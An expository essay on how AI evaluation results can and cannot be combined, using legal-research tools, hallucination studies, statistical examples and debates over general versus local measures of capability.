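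But suppose the application's search misses a controlling case, a past decision that the court has to follow, on 20% of requests. The first study couldn't detect this because the model never had to search, and the second couldn't because a missing case leaves no citation for the lawyers to check. One in five final memos would then have a serious defect, even though both studies' percentages are correct.

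Reynolds describes every study by five fields. Filling them in for this example shows how little the two studies have in common.

| Field | Benchmark study | Review study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | An application with a model and a legal database, plus the reviewing lawyers |
| Population | Questions that come with their texts | Routine research requests |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt and marking rules | Live search and written review instructions |
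| Outcome | Correct answers | Invented citations caught |
| Period | The model version and date of the test | The versions and dates of the trial |

The two studies can be linked only if the first one's conclusion matches the second one's starting point in all five fields. Where they differ, someone has to give separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter or show how to allow for it. Calling both populations "legal tasks" doesn't show that they match, because a population is a rule for deciding which cases count. Outcomes may also not be comparable even when both are percentages. A ten-point rise in benchmark accuracy needn't mean a ten-point fall in the share of memos that are defective.

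In the legal example, the firm could get evidence about missing cases by having lawyers list the controlling cases for each request before they see the draft. Reviewers would then compare every memo with the list. This wouldn't make the benchmark any more relevant.

Reynolds proposes that evaluators keep such a record, which he calls a projectibility audit. For each step in the argument, they fill in the five fields at both ends and name the differences that could invalidate the inference. Before seeing the final results, they also write down who could supply evidence about each difference and what result would count against the claim.

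### When every field matches and the prediction still fails

Two studies must have matching fields before their findings can be combined, but that isn't enough. The assumptions behind one study must also hold in the other, including those about what makes an effect larger or smaller. The final conclusion must also account for any uncertainty in the first study and any data the two studies share.

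Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another measures how many defects lawyers remove. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft is defective, and Z whether the final memo is defective. The prediction from score to final memo is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The first study supplies P(D | B). The formula also requires the chance that a defect survives review for systems with that score, but the second study supplies only P(Z | D), an average over all systems. Using the average is safe if the score doesn't help predict the final memo once the state of the draft is known. Otherwise the prediction will be right only if the errors happen to cancel.

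Reynolds describes a case in which sound studies don't add up to one conclusion, and hypothetical numbers show how badly the prediction can go wrong. Two systems each draft memos for the same 100 requests. The low-scoring system produces 40 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 39 of them. The high-scoring system produces only 10, but most of these omit a controlling case, and reviewers catch just 6. Across both systems, reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%.

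Someone who applied the 90% rate to both systems would predict four defective final memos from the low-scoring system and one from the high-scoring system. The true numbers are one and four, respectively. Both studies used the same systems, requests, reviewers and outcome, but the prediction made by combining them ranks the systems in the wrong order.

Reynolds accepts the objection that "defective draft" was too coarse an outcome, and recommends counting invented citations and missing cases separately, which would have exposed a mismatch. But nobody would know to do this just from comparing descriptions of the two studies. They would need to know how legal research goes wrong, so an audit is limited by the list of possible problems its authors think of.

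Reynolds also accepts that argument-based validity, in which evaluators must defend each step from a score to its use, already accommodates all of this. He adds a procedure for combining studies done by different people for different purposes. He has not yet tested whether evaluators who follow it catch more mistakes than those who don't.

### What legal research tools promised and delivered

Companies have sold legal tools that search a database for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Both companies inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of one component, the database, without publishing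 evidence for that inference.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) registered 202 legal questions in advance, put them to three commercial tools, and marked the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

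| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval probably helped. Westlaw's tool also produced the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

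Some of the errors show how a narrow promise can be true and still mislead. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer that linked to a real case decided by another judge. LexisNexis' *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses* presented the study as evidence that the company's product was better than its competitor's, and repeated the promise of hallucination-free linked citations. That promise is about whether a link leads to a real document, while the study measured whether the answer was true and the source supported it.

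Reynolds treats the incomplete answers as a real instance of the omission problem in his example. The comparison is loose, because a lawyer can see when a tool has refused to answer or given no citation, but has no sign that a case is missing. The hallucination rates are better evidence for his point that a trustworthy database doesn't guarantee trustworthy answers.

The figures describe products from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. For this reason, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in reading the study now. In the terms of Reynolds's audit, the period and the object have both changed. A lawyer can use the old rates to decide what to check, but not to estimate how often today's tools go wrong.

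### Evidence that fits more than one conclusion

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone never determine what to conclude about unobserved cases. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things examined before a certain future date and found green, and for blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue fits the evidence equally well. But it implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

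Benchmark results can also support more than one conclusion. A model that correctly answers 90% of a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when given the relevant law. Both descriptions fit all of its answers, but they predict different results when the model has to find the law itself. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

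Goodman answered that we should prefer terms like "green", which people have used successfully in many past predictions. This helps less with "reasoning", because most of the successful predictions using that term have been about people. Reynolds instead asks evaluators to say which description they are extending, and then to test cases where the rival descriptions lead to different predictions.

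If a model passes tests in law, mathematics and programming, it may have general intelligence, or it may only do well on short tasks in familiar formats, without tools or other people. Adding a chemistry test in the same format would cover another subject but would not help decide between these explanations. A long project with tools would be a better test, because the second explanation gives no reason to expect the model to succeed at it.

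### What averages leave out

Sometimes the evidence needed for the next step existed, but the first study's report discarded it. Suppose a developer tests a model on N questions, then adds irrelevant text to each question and tests it again. Let δᵢ be the change in the score on question i. The average change is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ

and the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, is

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |δᵢ|

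If half the scores rise by 0.2 and half fall by 0.2, L is 0 but INS is 0.2. A report that gave only L would make the model look stable. Reynolds cites 32 such comparisons by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which the median size of L was 0.0068 and the median INS was 0.0678, about ten times as large. A customer who relied on a few kinds of question could see a large change that the average concealed.

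A stable score can also hide a serious fault that was already there. Reynolds demonstrates this with simulated data, for which he set the true values himself. The worst tenth of the items have an expected loss of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after the irrelevant text is added. He estimated their loss at 0.79 and the change at 0.0013, both close to the true values. Someone who saw only measures of change would miss a fault that affects one case in ten. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

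Developers can't publish every possible statistic, and some test data are too sensitive to release. Reynolds suggests they keep the results for each test item and let outside evaluators examine them securely. Otherwise a customer can't find out whether a model fails on the cases that matter to her.

### Research traditions that ask different questions

Whole fields of research also differ in whether they study averages or worst cases. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions, with a few papers in more than one.

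| Tradition | Usual aim | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems by average performance | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying ability | 12% |
| Evals | Find dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guarantee limits on failure | 8% |
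| Real-world impact | Measure effects on people and their work | 3% |

Burden and colleagues chose the papers to show a variety of approaches, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. They also left out research on models' internal workings.

The traditions often use the same words for different things. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a system is safe to release, while a business may use it to mean a test of whether a system can take over a task. Burden and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the European Union's AI Act, where "evaluation" covers both measuring capabilities and identifying risks. An official who asks for a capability evaluation could therefore receive a sound study of something other than what they wanted to know.

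Even when two traditions study the same system, their results may not combine into one conclusion. A safety researcher can't work out from a benchmark average how bad the worst response is. Finding a single dangerous response also leaves a customer unsure how often the system will be useful. Trials with people could provide some of the evidence needed to connect such results, but they are rare in the sample and slower than the development of new models. Burden and colleagues argue for combining the traditions, and note that developers of leading models already use both benchmarks and safety evals. Other combinations are uncommon.

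### Evidence that no single organisation has

Different organisations also hold different parts of the evidence. A developer knows which version of the model it tested, with what prompts and on which questions. A law firm knows what its clients ask, how carefully its lawyers check the drafts, and which mistakes reach a court, so neither organisation can test the whole chain alone. Reynolds concludes that the developer should tell the firm whenever it changes the model, and that the firm should report failures that the developer's tests missed.

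Commercial interests can limit which tools researchers are able to test. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times, so the first version of their study left it out. According to LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024), others then questioned the study's method and fairness. Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access after the first results came out, and they found that the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

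Studies by different organisations may also be less independent than they look. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers that test language models, finds that in 86.7% of the papers whose main model it could identify, that model came from one of four families. GPT-4o or GPT-4 was the main model in 2,347 papers from 2025. Even if those papers cover many tasks, they are poor evidence about how much models from different developers vary.

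Shared test questions cause a similar problem. Suppose a model with some ability would pass a study of it 90% of the time, and a model without the ability would pass 30% of the time, unless the questions had leaked into the training data. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a leak, in which case either model would pass. Someone who starts at even odds should be 71% confident of the ability after one success. If ten studies all use questions from the same source, a single leak would affect all of them, and ten successes should raise that confidence only to 81%. If each study had its own questions and a separate 10% risk of a leak, ten successes should raise it above 99.9%.

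### Old results and general headlines

A reader can also go wrong after the research is finished, by applying an old result to a new system. *Frontier Lag* found that the typical paper tested models ten points behind the best ones. That figure depends on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a date. For the rest, the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year before. The gap exists under every assumption the audit tried, and under its main assumption it is growing by about four points a year.

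Many papers also leave out which system they tested. The audit counts 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of these name such a model. Most of the others give only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. Among papers on models that can reason before they answer, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts state whether reasoning was turned on.

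An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rise by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads in an abstract that AI fails at a diagnosis may not learn that the study tested an old model without tools. If she concludes that the system she uses would fail too, she is applying the result to a different system, under different conditions, at a later time.

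The audit didn't repeat any of the studies, so the doctor shouldn't assume that a newer model would succeed. It also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. A language model did most of the classification, usually from abstracts alone, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. As a remedy, the audit proposes that authors add about two sentences stating the exact model version, the level of capability their claim concerns, and whether the model was reasoning.

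### Whether a decision needs a general account of capability

Obstacles like these can make a unified approach look attractive. If researchers agreed on what the main capabilities are and how to measure them, they could use the result of one study as a premise in the next. A pluralist would reply that many decisions don't need this agreement, because people can directly study how well an AI system does the job they care about.

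Reynolds gives a detailed example of the pluralist approach, with invented results. An employment-law firm in Ontario wants an application to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice an employer must give. It tests the application on 200 past requests of each type, and lawyers review every draft. The firm will accept the application for a type of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective, and if no final memo in the test contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

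For termination clauses, one of 200 final memos is defective. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can go ahead. For notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective, and the firm rejects that use. When the researchers add irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, two of 200 memos are defective. The upper bound rises to 3.11%, which is slightly too high, so the question stays open.

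The firm reaches three different verdicts without deciding whether the model is good at legal reasoning. Its study doesn't confirm the developer's benchmark score either. All the memos came from one system with one score, so the score can't explain why some were defective and others weren't. Reynolds says the local evidence replaces the inference from the benchmark.

The pluralist can add that a general account may not stay true for long. Reynolds cites preliminary work by Krakauer (2026) on four benchmarks, in which a single dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. Once reasoning models appeared, it explained only 64%. But Zhu's twelve benchmarks still had one dominant dimension in July 2026, so it isn't clear that the pattern has ended.

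Tests can also agree with each other without predicting behaviour. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological tests designed for people. Scores on the sexism and racism tests were correlated, as the theory behind the tests predicts. But models that scored higher on sexism or racism tended to show less of it in matched tasks. A nomological network, which defines an ability by its relations to other things, could therefore look sound from the test scores alone and still mislead someone choosing a model for those tasks.

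A defender of unification can point out that local evidence takes a lot of work to collect and goes out of date. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 3%, the firm needs to check at least 99 final memos and find no defects. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995. It would have to test again whenever the model or database changed, although it could reuse its list of controlling cases and its marking rules. Without general measures, the firm would also have little idea which of the dozens of systems to test first. Reynolds accepts that benchmarks may be useful for that.

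Local evidence from direct testing requires fewer inferences, but the firm still has to infer how the system will handle future requests from how it handled past ones. The firm has to judge that next year's termination clauses will resemble last year's, and it needs to understand enough about the law and the software to know which changes would matter.

For the law firm, the pluralist has the better argument. The task is common, an expert can spot mistakes, and the firm can tolerate a few during testing. The case for a shared approach is stronger when nobody can test the outcome directly. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help an amateur attack a hospital can't stage real attacks to see how many succeed. She has to combine tests of the model, trials with novices and experts' knowledge of past attacks, probably from organisations that never planned to work together. She may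 not need a single theory of capability to do this, but she needs those organisations to describe what they tested in the same terms.
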